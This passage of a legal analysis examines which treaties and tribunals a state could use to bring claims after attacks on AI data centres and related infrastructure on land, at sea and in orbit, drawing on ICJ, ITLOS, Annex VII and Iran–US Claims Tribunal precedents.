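The Russian argument that matters most for other cases is that the Chicago Convention "does not apply to situations of armed conflict" (Russia's application, quoted in The Moscow Times, 2025). Article 89 gives this argument some support, because in case of war it leaves the affected states their freedom of action, whether they are fighting or neutral. But Article 89 does not provide that the whole convention lapses, and governments adopted Article 3 bis after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, so they clearly had military weapons in mind.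 If the ICJ accepts Russia's argument, the procedure will be of little use once a war has begun.

Article 3 bis does not protect buildings, so a struck state would do better to rely on Article 3(c), which forbids a state's military and other official aircraft from flying over another state without permission. A bomber or military drone that crossed the border to reach a data centre would appear to break this rule, though no court has decided such a claim. The Council could rule on the unauthorised flight but not on the use of force in general, and a missile probably would not count as an aircraft. The claim would be strongest after a single raid in peacetime, when Article 89 could not easily apply.

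The attacking state would presumably reply that the real dispute was about war and security. Four Arab states that closed their airspace to Qatar's aircraft in 2017 similarly argued that the real dispute was about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism. In 2020 the ICJ held that the ICAO Council could decide the aviation dispute even though it was part of a wider dispute.

### Attacks that endanger foreign officials

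The 1973 Protected Persons Convention covers attacks on diplomats, visiting ministers and other officials whom international law specially protects. It also covers violent attacks on their official premises, homes or vehicles when the attack is likely to endanger them. An ordinary data centre houses no such people, but the convention could matter if a strike hit a site during a foreign minister's visit, or hit an embassy's server room.

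This convention binds both the United States and Iran. EJIL: Talk!'s *Threat of ICJ Claim Based on Soleimani Assassination Remains a Card*, a post on an international law blog, notes that both ratified it without reservations. China and India have opted out of its court clause. In January 2024, Iran announced that it had twice invited the United States to negotiate over the 2020 American drone strike that killed General Qasem Soleimani in Baghdad. Under the convention, Iran could file a case only after negotiation, an arbitration request and then a six-month wait.

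Iran would also have to show that Soleimani was entitled to special protection. Iraq's prime minister at the time said that Soleimani had come with a message for talks with Saudi Arabia, which might make him a member of a special diplomatic mission. EJIL: Talk! finds the claim plausible but questions whether the United States owed any duty towards Iraq's guest, whether it knew of the mission, and whether the law of war displaces the convention. A claim over a strike on a data centre would face the same three difficulties, and the claimant would first have to identify a protected official.

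### The UN Convention against Cybercrime

A new convention might eventually cover sabotage by malware. The UN General Assembly adopted the Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It requires parties to criminalise breaking into computer systems and interfering with them. Under Article 63, a dispute goes first to negotiation, then to arbitration, and can go to the ICJ six months after the arbitration request.

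The convention is not in force and seems unlikely to be soon. It needs 40 parties (UNODC), but in July 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* listed only three ratifications, by Azerbaijan, Qatar and Vietnam, all of which had opted out of the ICJ clause. China, Russia, Iran and Saudi Arabia had signed but not ratified. The United States, Israel, the UAE, Bahrain and Oman were not listed. India and Kuwait signed in September, when the number of signatories reached 95, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Еще четыре государства подписали Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности* (2026).

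Russia first proposed the treaty, and Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* argues that Russia may have opened a way for other states to sue it. If Russia ratified without opting out of the court clause and then refused to help investigate hacking from its territory, a victim state could claim a breach of the duty to cooperate. Russia did not opt out of similar clauses in the UN conventions on organised crime and corruption, and if it opted out here, it would lose the right to sue others. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism,’ ‘subversion’* reported in August 2026 that the government planned to submit the convention to parliament by the end of the year, with reservations it had not yet disclosed.

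The argument works best against a government that shelters criminal hackers. The treaty requires governments to make hacking a crime but does not expressly forbid them to hack, so if a state's own intelligence service wrecked a data centre, the claimant would face the difficulty Ukraine met under the financing convention. The claimant could still sue over a refusal to investigate or cooperate, but a judgment on that might not cover the damage.

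The older Budapest Convention on cybercrime is in force, and Meduza counts 82 parties, including the United States and Israel. Just Security calls the convention's dispute clause similar, but that clause sends a dispute to the ICJ only "as agreed upon by the Parties concerned", so the attacking state would have to consent again.

### World Trade Organization panels

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has its own compulsory procedure. A member that believes another has broken trade rules can request consultations and, if these do not settle the dispute within 60 days, ask for a panel. The respondent cannot ultimately block the panel. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the Gulf monarchies are members, but Iran is not.

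A struck state would have to describe the attack as a government measure affecting trade in goods or services. Even if a WTO panel accepted that, the attacking state would rely on the security exception, which lets a member take action "it considers necessary" for its essential security in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The words "it considers" give governments far more freedom than the exceptions in the Iranian and Nicaraguan friendship treaties did.

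Ukraine challenged Russia's restrictions on the transit of Ukrainian goods, and Russia invoked the exception. In 2019 a panel rejected Russia's argument that panels could not review the matter, and held that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed. But it largely left Russia to judge, in good faith, whether the measures were necessary, and Russia won. The United States maintains that panels cannot review a member's decision to invoke the exception.

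WTO dispute settlement is better suited to challenging a ban on chip exports than a military strike. Its remedies normally require a member to change a measure in future and do not compensate for past damage, so a win would not pay for rebuilding the facility. The losing side can also block a panel report by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since December 2019.

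### What Ukraine's genocide case could and could not reach

Ukraine tried to bring Russia's full-scale invasion before the ICJ through a narrow treaty, the 1948 Genocide Convention. It sued on 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion began. Russia had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, but both countries were parties to the Convention and bound by its court clause.

President Vladimir Putin justified the invasion partly by saying that Ukraine was committing genocide in the eastern Donbas region. Ukraine denied this and, without accusing Russia of genocide, asked the Court to declare that Ukraine had not committed genocide there and that Russia's use of force violated the convention. It argued that the duty to prevent and punish genocide gives no state a right to invade another on a false accusation.

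On 16 March 2022 the Court ordered Russia, by 13 votes to 2, to suspend its military operations immediately. The Court found that Ukraine plausibly had a right under the convention not to be invaded for the purpose of preventing an alleged genocide. Russia did not comply, but Ukraine had obtained a binding order within three weeks of the invasion.

The Court took a stricter view in February 2024, when it decided the preliminary objections. It applied the test from *Oil Platforms*, which asks whether the acts complained of could violate the treaty, and held by 12 votes to 4 that the use of force could not. The Genocide Convention did not govern the invasion even if Russia had made the accusation in bad faith and used it as a pretext, though the invasion might violate other rules of international law. The Court kept only Ukraine's request for a declaration that it had not committed genocide.

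So the part of the case about the invasion ended, leaving the part about Ukraine's own conduct. Russia then filed counter-claims accusing Ukraine of genocide.

A struck state could make the same mistake. Suppose a government bombed a data centre and said that criminals were using it to attack hospitals. Even if the struck state proved this false, a convention on cybercrime would still not prohibit the bombing. To reach the merits, the state needs a treaty duty that the attack itself could break, such as the rule against unauthorised military flights. The best reason to try a weaker claim is that the Court might issue a quick order before it looks closely at jurisdiction.

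### How much negotiation is enough

The convention against racial discrimination allows a state to take a dispute to the ICJ if it is "not settled by negotiation". Georgia lost its case against Russia, by 10 votes to 6, because the Court read those words as requiring an attempt to negotiate. The judges found that a dispute about racial discrimination had arisen only on 9 August 2008, after the fighting began, so Georgia had three days to negotiate before it sued on 12 August.

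During those days the two governments accused each other in public and at the Security Council. The Court held that protests and accusations are not negotiations. The claimant must genuinely try to discuss the dispute in order to settle it, and that discussion must concern the treaty's subject, so talks about a ceasefire alone would not have been enough. Five of the dissenting judges wrote jointly that the majority had been too formal and that further talks had no realistic prospect of success.

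Ukraine prepared more carefully for its case on the financing of terrorism. It exchanged diplomatic notes with Russia for about two years and attended four rounds of talks in Minsk. In 2019 the Court found this sufficient.

A state whose AI facility is struck should send the other side a note soon after the attack that identifies the convention and the duty at issue and proposes a date for talks. If the talks fail or the other side ignores the invitation, the state should request arbitration in writing. The case can still go ahead if the other side does not reply, but the claimant then normally has to wait six months, during which it cannot ask the ICJ for an order to prevent more strikes.

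An outright refusal to arbitrate can shorten the six-month wait. The United States and Britain accused two Libyans of the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, and demanded their surrender. Libya proposed arbitration under the Montreal Convention in January 1992 and sued both countries in March. In 1998 the Court held that their refusal to arbitrate had released Libya from the wait. An attacking government that wants to delay a case may therefore do better to keep talking than to reject arbitration.

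### Pacts that cover all legal disputes

Under two regional treaties, the Pact of Bogotá and the European Convention for the Peaceful Settlement of Disputes, members can take legal disputes of almost any kind to the ICJ. A member could therefore sue another directly for breaching the ban on the use of force, without having to fit the attack into a treaty on a narrower subject. But the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, Iran and the Gulf monarchies belong to neither treaty.

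The Pact of Bogotá dates from 1948 and has 14 members: Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Haiti, Honduras, Mexico, Nicaragua, Panama, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Brazil, Chile and Mexico have large data centres. Brazil has not consented to the court's jurisdiction under the optional clause, but it has done so through the pact.

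The Pact of Bogotá has already been used to bring a case about armed attacks. In 1986 Nicaragua sued Honduras, saying that rebels were attacking it from Honduran territory. Honduras had just excluded armed conflicts from its optional clause declaration and argued that the exclusion also limited its consent under the pact. In 1988 the Court unanimously disagreed, holding that only a reservation to the pact itself could limit that consent. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1992, after relations improved, but the ruling means that a member's military exclusion under the optional clause does not stop other members from suing it under the pact.

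The pact does not cover matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction, or matters that an agreement or a judgment has already settled. It also bars a government from taking up its nationals' claims if those nationals could have gone to the other state's courts. That could stop a claim for a company's losses, but it should not stop the struck state from suing over the attack on its territory. A respondent can also argue that direct negotiations could still settle the dispute, though the Court will look at the evidence for itself.

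A member must give a year's notice to leave the pact. Colombia gave notice on 27 November 2012, after the Court fixed its maritime boundary with Nicaragua, and Nicaragua sued it again on 26 November 2013. Colombia claimed that its notice barred new cases immediately. In 2016 the Court rejected this and held that Nicaragua could still sue under the pact until the year was over.

The European convention dates from 1957. Its 14 parties are Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Liechtenstein, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Norway, Slovakia, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. France, Ireland, Poland and Spain are not parties. Germany used the convention to sue Italy in 2008 over Italian court judgments that awarded compensation for Nazi crimes.

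The convention matters most for claims against Germany and Britain, whose optional clause declarations are hard to use. Germany's declaration excludes military deployments and Britain's requires six months' notice of a claim, but neither condition applies to claims under the convention. If Britain sabotaged a data centre in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could sue under the convention without first warning Britain and waiting. Britain could not avoid the case by suddenly withdrawing from the convention, since a party must give six months' notice to leave.

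The convention excludes matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction and disputes about facts from before it bound both parties. In 2005 the ICJ dismissed Liechtenstein's claim against Germany under the second exclusion. The claim concerned property that Czechoslovakia had confiscated after the Second World War, and the real cause of the dispute dated from 1945. A party may refuse the convention's procedures for conciliation and arbitration, but not the ICJ's jurisdiction. When it joins, it may also exclude clearly defined categories of dispute by reservation, and other parties can then rely on that reservation against it. If the respondent's own courts can hear the dispute, the respondent can insist that they reach a final decision first, within a reasonable time.

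## Facilities at sea and in orbit

Some AI facilities stand in the sea or run along the seabed, and an attack on one may let the attacked state bring a case that it could not bring over an attack on land. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) lets one party take another to compulsory arbitration, or in some cases to a court, over a dispute about "the interpretation or application" of the convention. A government accepts this when it joins and can opt out for only a few kinds of dispute. These include disputes about military activities, for which several major naval powers have opted out.

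Neither side could bring a claim under the convention over the strikes of March 2026, even if the targets had been offshore. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have never signed it, and Iran and the UAE signed it but did not ratify it. Bahrain is a party, but it cannot use the convention to bring a claim against Iran because Iran has not ratified it.

### How compulsory arbitration works

Ukraine's case against Russia over three naval vessels shows that the early stages of a case can move quickly. On 25 November 2018 Russian coast guard ships fired on one of the vessels near the Kerch Strait, which joins the Black Sea to the Sea of Azov, and seized all three with their 24 crew members. Russia then prosecuted the crew for illegally crossing its border.

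The claimant must first exchange views with the other government about how to settle the dispute. This takes less time than the negotiations that many terrorism conventions require. On 15 March 2019 Ukraine sent Russia a note asking for a reply within ten days. Russia answered on the tenth day that "possible" comments would follow separately, and Ukraine served its claim on 1 April. In *Case Concerning the Detention of Three Ukrainian Naval Vessels* (2019), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea found that the deadline was not arbitrary and that Ukraine could reasonably conclude that further talks were pointless.

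The next step depends on which forum each state has chosen. The options are the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, the ICJ, ordinary arbitration under the convention's Annex VII, and arbitration by specialists for subjects such as fishing and pollution. If both states have chosen the same forum, as Britain and the Netherlands have with the ICJ, the case goes there. If their choices differ, or if either has made none, the case goes to an Annex VII tribunal of five arbitrators. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague has provided the secretariat for 14 of the 15 Annex VII cases so far (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

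The claimant names one arbitrator in its notice, and the respondent has 30 days to name another. The two governments have 60 days from the notice to agree on the remaining three. If the respondent names nobody or the governments cannot agree, the claimant can ask the president of the Hamburg tribunal to fill the empty seats. When the Philippines sued China in 2013 over the South China Sea, China refused to take part, and the president appointed four of the five arbitrators.

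The struck state can ask for provisional measures before the full tribunal is in place. If the two sides have not agreed on another court within two weeks of the request, the Hamburg tribunal can decide it. The judges need to find only that the future arbitrators would prima facie have jurisdiction and that the matter is urgent. Ukraine applied on 16 April, and on 25 May the tribunal ordered Russia to release the vessels and their crews, although Russia did not attend the hearing. Ukraine therefore had a binding order about ten weeks after its first note, when it could not yet have filed a case under most of the terrorism conventions.

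As at the ICJ, the arbitrators can give a final award even if the respondent takes no part, once they have checked their jurisdiction and the merits of the claim. In 2013, Russian forces seized the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* after a protest at an oil platform. The Netherlands, whose flag the ship flew, brought a case. Russia took no part, but the arbitrators ruled for the Netherlands and in 2017 awarded it about €5.4 million.

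A respondent that takes part can cause more delay. In November 2023 Russia challenged two of the arbitrators in the naval vessels case because they had voted for a statement on aggression in Ukraine issued by the Institute of International Law, an association of scholars. The other three arbitrators upheld the challenge by two votes to one. When the Hamburg president appointed replacements, Russia called the appointments invalid and suspended its participation. The arbitrators rejected that objection by four votes to one, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Decision on the Objection to the Constitution of the Arbitral Tribunal* (2025).

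The arbitrators planned to hear the merits of Ukraine's case in January 2026 but postponed the hearing after the Russian arbitrator withdrew for health reasons (Permanent Court of Arbitration, *Postponement of Hearing on the Merits*, 2026). His successor joined in February. The case was still pending in June, more than seven years after Ukraine filed it.

### What must connect the attack to the sea

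If a warship fired a cruise missile at a data centre 30 kilometres inland, the struck state would have to explain how the attack breached UNCLOS. The convention deals with matters such as navigation, fishing, cables, offshore structures and pollution, but does not protect buildings on land.

The struck state's best argument would start from Article 301 of UNCLOS, which requires states to refrain from using force against the territorial integrity of any state when they exercise their rights under the convention. A warship at sea is exercising a right of navigation, so a government that launches the strike from one arguably breaches UNCLOS as well as the UN Charter. The argument is stronger if the ship was in the struck state's territorial sea, which extends up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships may pass through that zone only if their passage is "innocent", and under Article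 19 it is not innocent if they use force against the coastal state or try to interfere with its communications or other facilities.

Tribunals also have a precedent for ruling on force. In 2000 Surinamese navy boats ordered an oil rig working for Guyana's licence holder to leave a disputed area. In 2007 an Annex VII tribunal held that the order was an unlawful threat of force.

The argument would probably still fail, because tribunals ask what a dispute is really about. In 2015, the arbitrators in a case between Mauritius and Britain over the Chagos Islands said that an incidental connection with the convention was not enough. A missile fired from a lorry would have done the same damage to the data centre, so it is hard to treat the ship's position at sea as the main subject of the complaint. By contrast, the rig that Suriname had threatened was itself offshore. The *Arctic Sunrise* arbitrators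 also held that their power to apply other rules of international law did not let them decide claims that another treaty had been breached.

A claim about the ship's conduct in the territorial sea has a better chance, but a tribunal that accepted it might rule only on the ship's passage and award nothing for the building. The law is less settled farther out, in the exclusive economic zone, which reaches up to 200 nautical miles from the coast. *Military Activities* (2025), a chapter in a book on the zone, explains that some maritime powers think their navies may operate in another state's zone much as they do on the high seas.

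The convention does not cover every kind of harm at sea. In a separate case over the Black Sea and the Sea of Azov, Ukraine complained that Russia had seized two Ukrainian-flagged drilling rigs off Crimea. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Publication of Award* (2026), the arbitrators ruled on 22 April 2026 that they could not hear this complaint because no article of the convention covered the transfer of ownership. They could hear a complaint that Russia had re-registered the rigs under its own flag, since the convention has rules on the nationality of ships, but they rejected it on the merits.

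A floating data centre registered as a ship could raise the same problem. Its flag state could invoke the rules that protect ships, such as freedom of navigation on the high seas. But an attacker that simply took the servers might argue that the convention does not cover who owns them.

### Undersea data centres and offshore power

Microsoft ran an experimental data centre with 864 servers on the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company HiCloud opened a commercial undersea data centre off the island of Hainan in 2023, according to the University of Georgia's *China Opens World’s First Wind-Powered Underwater Data Center*.

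A newer site off Shanghai runs on offshore wind and is meant partly for AI. China Daily reported that it officially began operating in May 2026 (*Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center*, 2026). It lies 10 kilometres from the coast and 10 metres under water (Flanders-China, *Underwater data center linked to offshore wind farm off Shanghai coast*). The first phase has a capacity of 2.3 megawatts and consists of one undersea module, two main power cables and a control centre on land (Zhang, *World's First 'Offshore Wind Direct-Linked' Underwater Data Center Goes Online in Shanghai*, 2026). The owners plan to expand the site to 24 megawatts.

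An attacker could disable such a site by bombing its control centre on land, in which case the claimant would again have to rely on Article 301. If the attacker instead cut the cables or wrecked the module, the claim would have a more direct connection to the sea.

The claimant's legal position also depends on where the module lies, and would be strongest in the exclusive economic zone. There the coastal state has the sole right to produce energy from wind and water and to authorise structures for economic purposes, and other states must have "due regard" to its rights. A government that blew up a wind farm supplying a data centre would interfere with the coastal state's rights under the convention, whoever owned the turbines. The claim is similar if the data centre itself stands in the zone.

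A coastal state has full sovereignty over its territorial sea, but fewer of the convention's articles protect its structures there. If a foreign ship damaged one, the state could rely on the rules on innocent passage. The Shanghai site is probably in internal waters, which the convention regulates even less. China measures its maritime zones from a line through islands well to the east, and the water on the landward side of that line is legally much like a lake or a harbour.

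Russia argued in the Black Sea case that an Annex VII tribunal cannot hear disputes about internal waters because UNCLOS does not regulate those waters. The arbitrators disagreed in April 2026. They asked whether each claim concerned an article of the convention. They held that the articles on the marine environment also apply in internal waters, and found that the convention has a general framework for navigation in internal waters.

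A state whose undersea data centre was destroyed in internal waters might therefore have to sue over pollution or navigation, and it might receive no money even if it won. The arbitrators found that Russia had not properly assessed the environmental effects of its bridge, power cables and gas pipelines across the Kerch Strait. They refused compensation and issued only a declaration, nearly ten years after Ukraine had filed its case.

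### The military activities exception

Article 298 lets a state exclude "disputes concerning military activities" from compulsory procedures, including activities by government ships and aircraft in non-commercial service. Russia did so when it ratified the convention in 1997, and South Korea did in 2006. UNCLOS Debate's web page *Other parties will respect U.S. declaration on "military activities"* also lists Britain, France, China and Canada. Japan, India and the Netherlands have not excluded these disputes.

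A state that excludes military disputes cannot bring one against another party to the convention without that party's consent. China, which has the best-known undersea data centres, has excluded them, so it could not use the convention to sue Japan or India over a naval attack on those centres, even though neither country has made the same exclusion. A state can withdraw its exclusion, as Argentina did in part in October 2012, just before it sued Ghana for detaining an Argentine navy ship.

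Governments can also opt out at any time, with no notice period. An attacking state could do so the day before a strike, or after it, as long as the claimant had not yet filed.

China, Russia, Britain, France, Canada and South Korea have also excluded disputes that the UN Security Council is dealing with. If a state took an attack on it to the Council and then sued one of these countries, that country might have a second objection to the case.

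UNCLOS does not define "military activities", and four tribunals have tried to say what the words cover.

In the South China Sea arbitration, the Philippines complained that China had damaged reefs by building artificial islands on them. The islands had obvious military uses, but Chinese leaders had said publicly that they were for civilian purposes. In a 2016 award that China rejects, the arbitrators held that they would not call an activity military when the government responsible had consistently denied, at the highest level, that it was. The Philippines also complained that Chinese ships had tried to stop supplies from reaching Philippine marines on a grounded navy vessel. The arbitrators refused to decide that complaint because they considered the standoff between Philippine armed forces and Chinese military and paramilitary ships "a quintessentially military situation".

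In 2019 the Hamburg judges had to decide whether the exception prevented them from ordering Russia to release the Ukrainian vessels. They said neither the type of ship nor the parties' descriptions could settle the question, because navies and coast guards now often work together and governments may describe events to suit themselves. The test is "an objective evaluation of the nature of the activities in question".

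The judges concluded by 19 votes to 1 that Russia's actions had probably been law enforcement. The two countries disagreed about the right to pass through a strait, which is not a military matter in itself. Russia had opened fire only after the Ukrainian vessels had given up and turned away, while its coast guard was chasing them to make an arrest. Russia had then charged the crews with an ordinary crime.

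The arbitrators looked at the same events in more detail and reached a result less favourable to Ukraine. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on the Preliminary Objections of the Russian Federation* (2022) divides the incident into three phases.

- *The standoff.* Russian ships, backed by a warship and military helicopters, held the Ukrainian vessels for about eight hours. The vessels were on a military mission with orders to sail covertly. This was military activity, and the arbitrators had no jurisdiction over it.
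- *The chase and arrest.* Military activity ended either when the Ukrainian vessels turned for home or when Russian forces boarded them. The arbitrators wanted more argument on which it was and postponed the decision to the merits.
- *The detention and prosecutions.* Russia was applying its criminal law, so this was not military activity and Ukraine's claim could go ahead.

Ukraine had argued that an activity must be either military or law enforcement. The arbitrators rejected this strict division. An encounter can begin as one and turn into the other. The arbitrators have not yet decided when that change happened in this case.

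A struck state's own description of an attack could be used against it. The day after the incident, Ukraine told the Security Council that Russia had committed an act of aggression, and it later asked Russia to treat the crews as prisoners of war. The arbitrators said these statements did not bind Ukraine, but used them as evidence that Ukraine had seen the incident as military. A government that has lost an undersea data centre would naturally call the attack aggression. That description would support a claim under the UN Charter at the ICJ, if the government had a basis for one, but weaken a claim under UNCLOS. The government's first diplomatic note should also identify the rights at sea that the attack violated.

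The exception does not exclude every dispute that arises during a war. In 2020, in an earlier ruling in the Black Sea case, the arbitrators limited it to disputes "whose subject-matter is military activities". If a coast guard seized equipment from a floating data centre because the operator had no permit, a claim over the seizure could probably proceed even if the two countries were fighting elsewhere.

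The United States would like a wider exception for military activities. UNCLOS Debate's *U.S. has resolved the ambiguity in military activities exemption clause* reproduces a draft declaration for American accession that would give each state the "exclusive right" to decide which activities are military, without review. That is hard to reconcile with the Hamburg tribunal's objective test, under which the respondent's own description does not settle whether an activity was military.

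### Is covert cable-cutting a military activity?

*The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that undersea cables carry about 95 per cent of international data traffic and lists recent breaks in the Red Sea, near Taiwan and in the Norwegian Arctic. Ships often break cables by accident, so the claimant would first have to prove that the cut was deliberate and that the respondent government had ordered it. Taiwan is not a party to the convention, so it could not bring such a claim itself.

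UNCLOS lets every state lay cables on the high seas and, with some limits, in other states' exclusive economic zones. It does not expressly forbid a state to cut them. But the freedom to lay a cable would mean little if other governments could then destroy it, and states must use the high seas with due regard for the interests of others. A claimant would have a stronger position than under the terrorism conventions, because UNCLOS gives a right of its own to the state that laid the cable or whose companies did.

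If the crew was acting secretly for a government, law enforcement seems the wrong description. An agent who drags an anchor across a cable at night, and whose government denies involvement, is not enforcing a law the way a coast guard does when it stops a ship for laying cable without a permit. Calling the act law enforcement would not help the attacking state anyway, because Article 298 excludes law enforcement disputes only when they concern fishing or marine research.

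So it matters whether the cutting was military. If a navy submarine did it, it almost certainly was. The 2022 award describes military activities as those that military vessels, or government vessels performing military functions, would undertake. Navies have long cut enemy cables. Abuwasel cites American forces, who cut British-owned telegraph lines during the Spanish-American War of 1898.

That description is harder to apply to a merchant ship whose captain took money from a civilian intelligence agency in peacetime. The respondent would stress that the purpose was to damage a rival's communications, as a navy might. The claimant would answer that no armed forces were facing each other, that the ship was commercial, and that sabotage does not become military just because a navy could have done it. The claimant seems to have the better argument, but no tribunal has decided the point.

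The attacking government would also have to explain why it was relying on the exception. If it had publicly called the break an accident, the claimant could cite the South China Sea ruling and ask the arbitrators to hold the government to that statement. The government could still argue that, if the claimant's allegations were true, the operation would have been military. That argument might succeed despite the earlier statement, because the Hamburg judges treated a party's description as only one factor.

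If the claimant cannot prove who ordered the cut, it may still have a claim, though a weaker one, against the state whose flag the ship flew. Each party to the convention must make it a crime for ships under its flag to break a cable deliberately or through culpable negligence. A flag state with no such law has breached the convention, whoever hired the ship, though a tribunal might not make it pay for the cable.

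Abuwasel argues that UNCLOS complicates enforcement because it leaves jurisdiction mainly to flag states. This rule limits which countries may try a ship's crew, but it does not prevent one government from taking another to arbitration. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed charges against officers of the tanker *Eagle S*, whose anchor had broken cables in the Gulf of Finland, because it found that Finland lacked criminal jurisdiction.

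### Data centres in orbit

Companies have also begun to test AI computing in space. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia AI processor in November 2025, and Abuwasel expects commercial satellites to become targets, as data centres have. The 1972 Space Liability Convention covers damage that one state's space object causes to another state, and it binds the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Iran and the UAE. The state that launched the object is liable for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but it is liable for damage to another state's satellite in space only if it, or someone for whom it is responsible, was at fault. Deliberately ramming an orbital data centre would surely count as fault. But the claimant must also show that a "space object" caused the damage, which would exclude malware or a laser fired from the ground. It is unclear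 whether a ground-launched missile that never enters orbit would qualify as a space object.

The claimant first presents its claim through diplomatic channels, normally within a year of the damage. If a year of negotiation fails, either state can require a claims commission with one member from each side and a jointly chosen chair. The attacking state cannot block the commission by refusing to appoint anyone, because the UN Secretary-General can name the chair, who can then sit alone. But the commission's decision is binding only if both states have agreed to that; otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith. A few states, including Austria and Canada, have declared that they will treat such decisions as binding towards others that accept the same obligation. No state has used a commission. Canada claimed compensation after a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive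 debris over its territory in 1978, but settled with the Soviet Union for C$3 million.

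## The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal and consent given after a strike

Iran has no obvious way to sue the United States at the ICJ over the bombings of 2025 and 2026, because the Treaty of Amity has ended. But it can still take some disputes to the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal in The Hague. The two countries created the tribunal in January 1981 through the Algiers Accords, which ended the hostage crisis at the American embassy in Tehran. Iran has reportedly filed a claim there, numbered A-34, over the American strikes of June 2025.

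### What Iran has filed

On 22 June 2025, near the end of a 12-day war between Israel and Iran, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. According to The New Region, a news site, Iran registered a petition about the war with the Tribunal in February 2026. Iran wants the Tribunal to order an end to American interference, guarantees that the attacks will not happen again, and full compensation. Iran International's *Iran files case against US at Hague arbitration court* (2026) cites a May report by the Iranian news agency Tasnim, which described the case as a complaint about economic sanctions, threats of force and the attacks on nuclear facilities.

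Almost all of this comes from Iranian officials and media. *Case A-34*, an article from the London barristers' group Doughty Street Chambers, says only that Iran has "reportedly" registered the case and that few details are public.

There is even less evidence of another claim. Israel National News reported that on 22 November 2026 Majid Ansari, Iran's vice president for legal affairs, said a complaint over the February 2026 attacks was nearly ready to submit. Iran does not appear to have filed it by early December. The reported bombing of data centres in Tehran would probably belong in that claim, because it happened in March, after Iran had registered A-34.

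Iran's own courts, not the Tribunal, awarded the $290 billion in judgments. That total was less than $40 billion when the current effort began, according to the official quoted in Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026).

### Why a tribunal from 1981 can still take a case

Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and the United States froze Iran's assets. Algeria mediated and recorded the agreement in two declarations. Iran released 52 Americans, and the United States agreed to return the assets and end lawsuits against Iran in American courts. Both governments agreed to send claims by companies and citizens to the new Tribunal. The Tribunal has nine members. Each government appoints three, and those six choose the other three.

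Private claims had to exist on 19 January 1981, and claimants had to file them by 19 January 1982, so an Iranian company whose data centre was bombed in 2026 cannot bring one. Article III of the *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) exempts disputes between the two governments about the main declaration from the filing deadline, and the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal confirms on its website that these "A" claims have none. Some press reports in May misread the deadline and said that Iran's government was also too late.

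Paragraph 17 of the main declaration, reproduced in Overheid.nl's *Notawisseling tussen de Regering van het Koninkrijk der Nederlanden en de Regering* (1981), lets either government submit a dispute about the "interpretation or performance of any provision" to binding arbitration, and mentions damages as a possible remedy. The United States would also find this consent harder to withdraw than its consent under the Treaty of Amity, which it ended with a year's notice. The Accords' one exit clause let either side cancel only before the hostages had left Iran.

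As under any treaty's court clause, Iran has to show a breach of the treaty itself, in this case the Accords. It relies on paragraph 1, in which the United States pledged that it "is and from now on will be" American policy not to intervene, "politically or militarily", in Iran's internal affairs. Iran made no such pledge, so the United States could not use paragraph 1 to sue Iran over the drone strikes on Amazon's buildings.

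### Is the pledge binding?

Iran has relied on paragraph 1 before, in Case A-30, which it brought in August 1996 over American sanctions and alleged covert operations. The United States argued in its written defence that the paragraph's pledge was a political commitment with no legal force.

In its defence, the United States pointed out that paragraph 1 describes a "policy", whereas the rest of the Accords sets out exact duties about money and claims. It also relied on the history of the negotiations. Iran's parliament had demanded a promise that the United States would "in no way interfere" in Iran. Warren Christopher, the American negotiator, refused any express limit on future action and agreed only to a statement of existing policy. The United States added that Iran had apparently never complained of a breach of paragraph 1 until shortly before it filed A-30, even though the two navies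 had fought in the 1980s.

Aceris Law's *Could Iran Bring the U.S. to Arbitration Over Its Iran Strikes?* (2026), an analysis by an arbitration firm, argues that the pledge in paragraph 1 is binding. Paragraph 17 provides for arbitration over "any provision" of the declaration, which suggests that the two governments meant paragraph 1 to have legal effect, and the words "from now on" set no end date. An ICJ ruling on the Treaty of Amity weakens the point about paragraph 17. That treaty's court clause also covered the whole treaty, but the ICJ still held that the treaty's promise of "firm and enduring peace" was only an objective. Iran's better argument is that paragraph 1 is more specific than that promise, since it names the conduct the United States is to avoid.

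The Tribunal can hear this argument whichever side is right, because a disagreement about whether paragraph 1 binds the United States is a dispute about how to interpret that paragraph. Iran will lose on that point if the Tribunal finds that the pledge is political rather than legally binding.

### Is bombing an intervention in internal affairs?

The United States also argued in A-30 that paragraph 1 covers less than the general ban on intervention. International texts usually forbid intervention in a state's "internal or external affairs", but paragraph 1 mentions only internal affairs. The United States said its measures were a response to Iran's behaviour abroad, especially its support for terrorism.

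Doughty Street Chambers expects the United States to use the same defence in A-34, presenting the strikes as a matter of international security. In A-30, the United States also stressed that paragraph 1 does not mention economic measures. That argument will not help it in A-34, because the paragraph expressly mentions military measures. There is also little doubt about who carried out the strikes, whereas in A-30 Iran had to prove secret operations.

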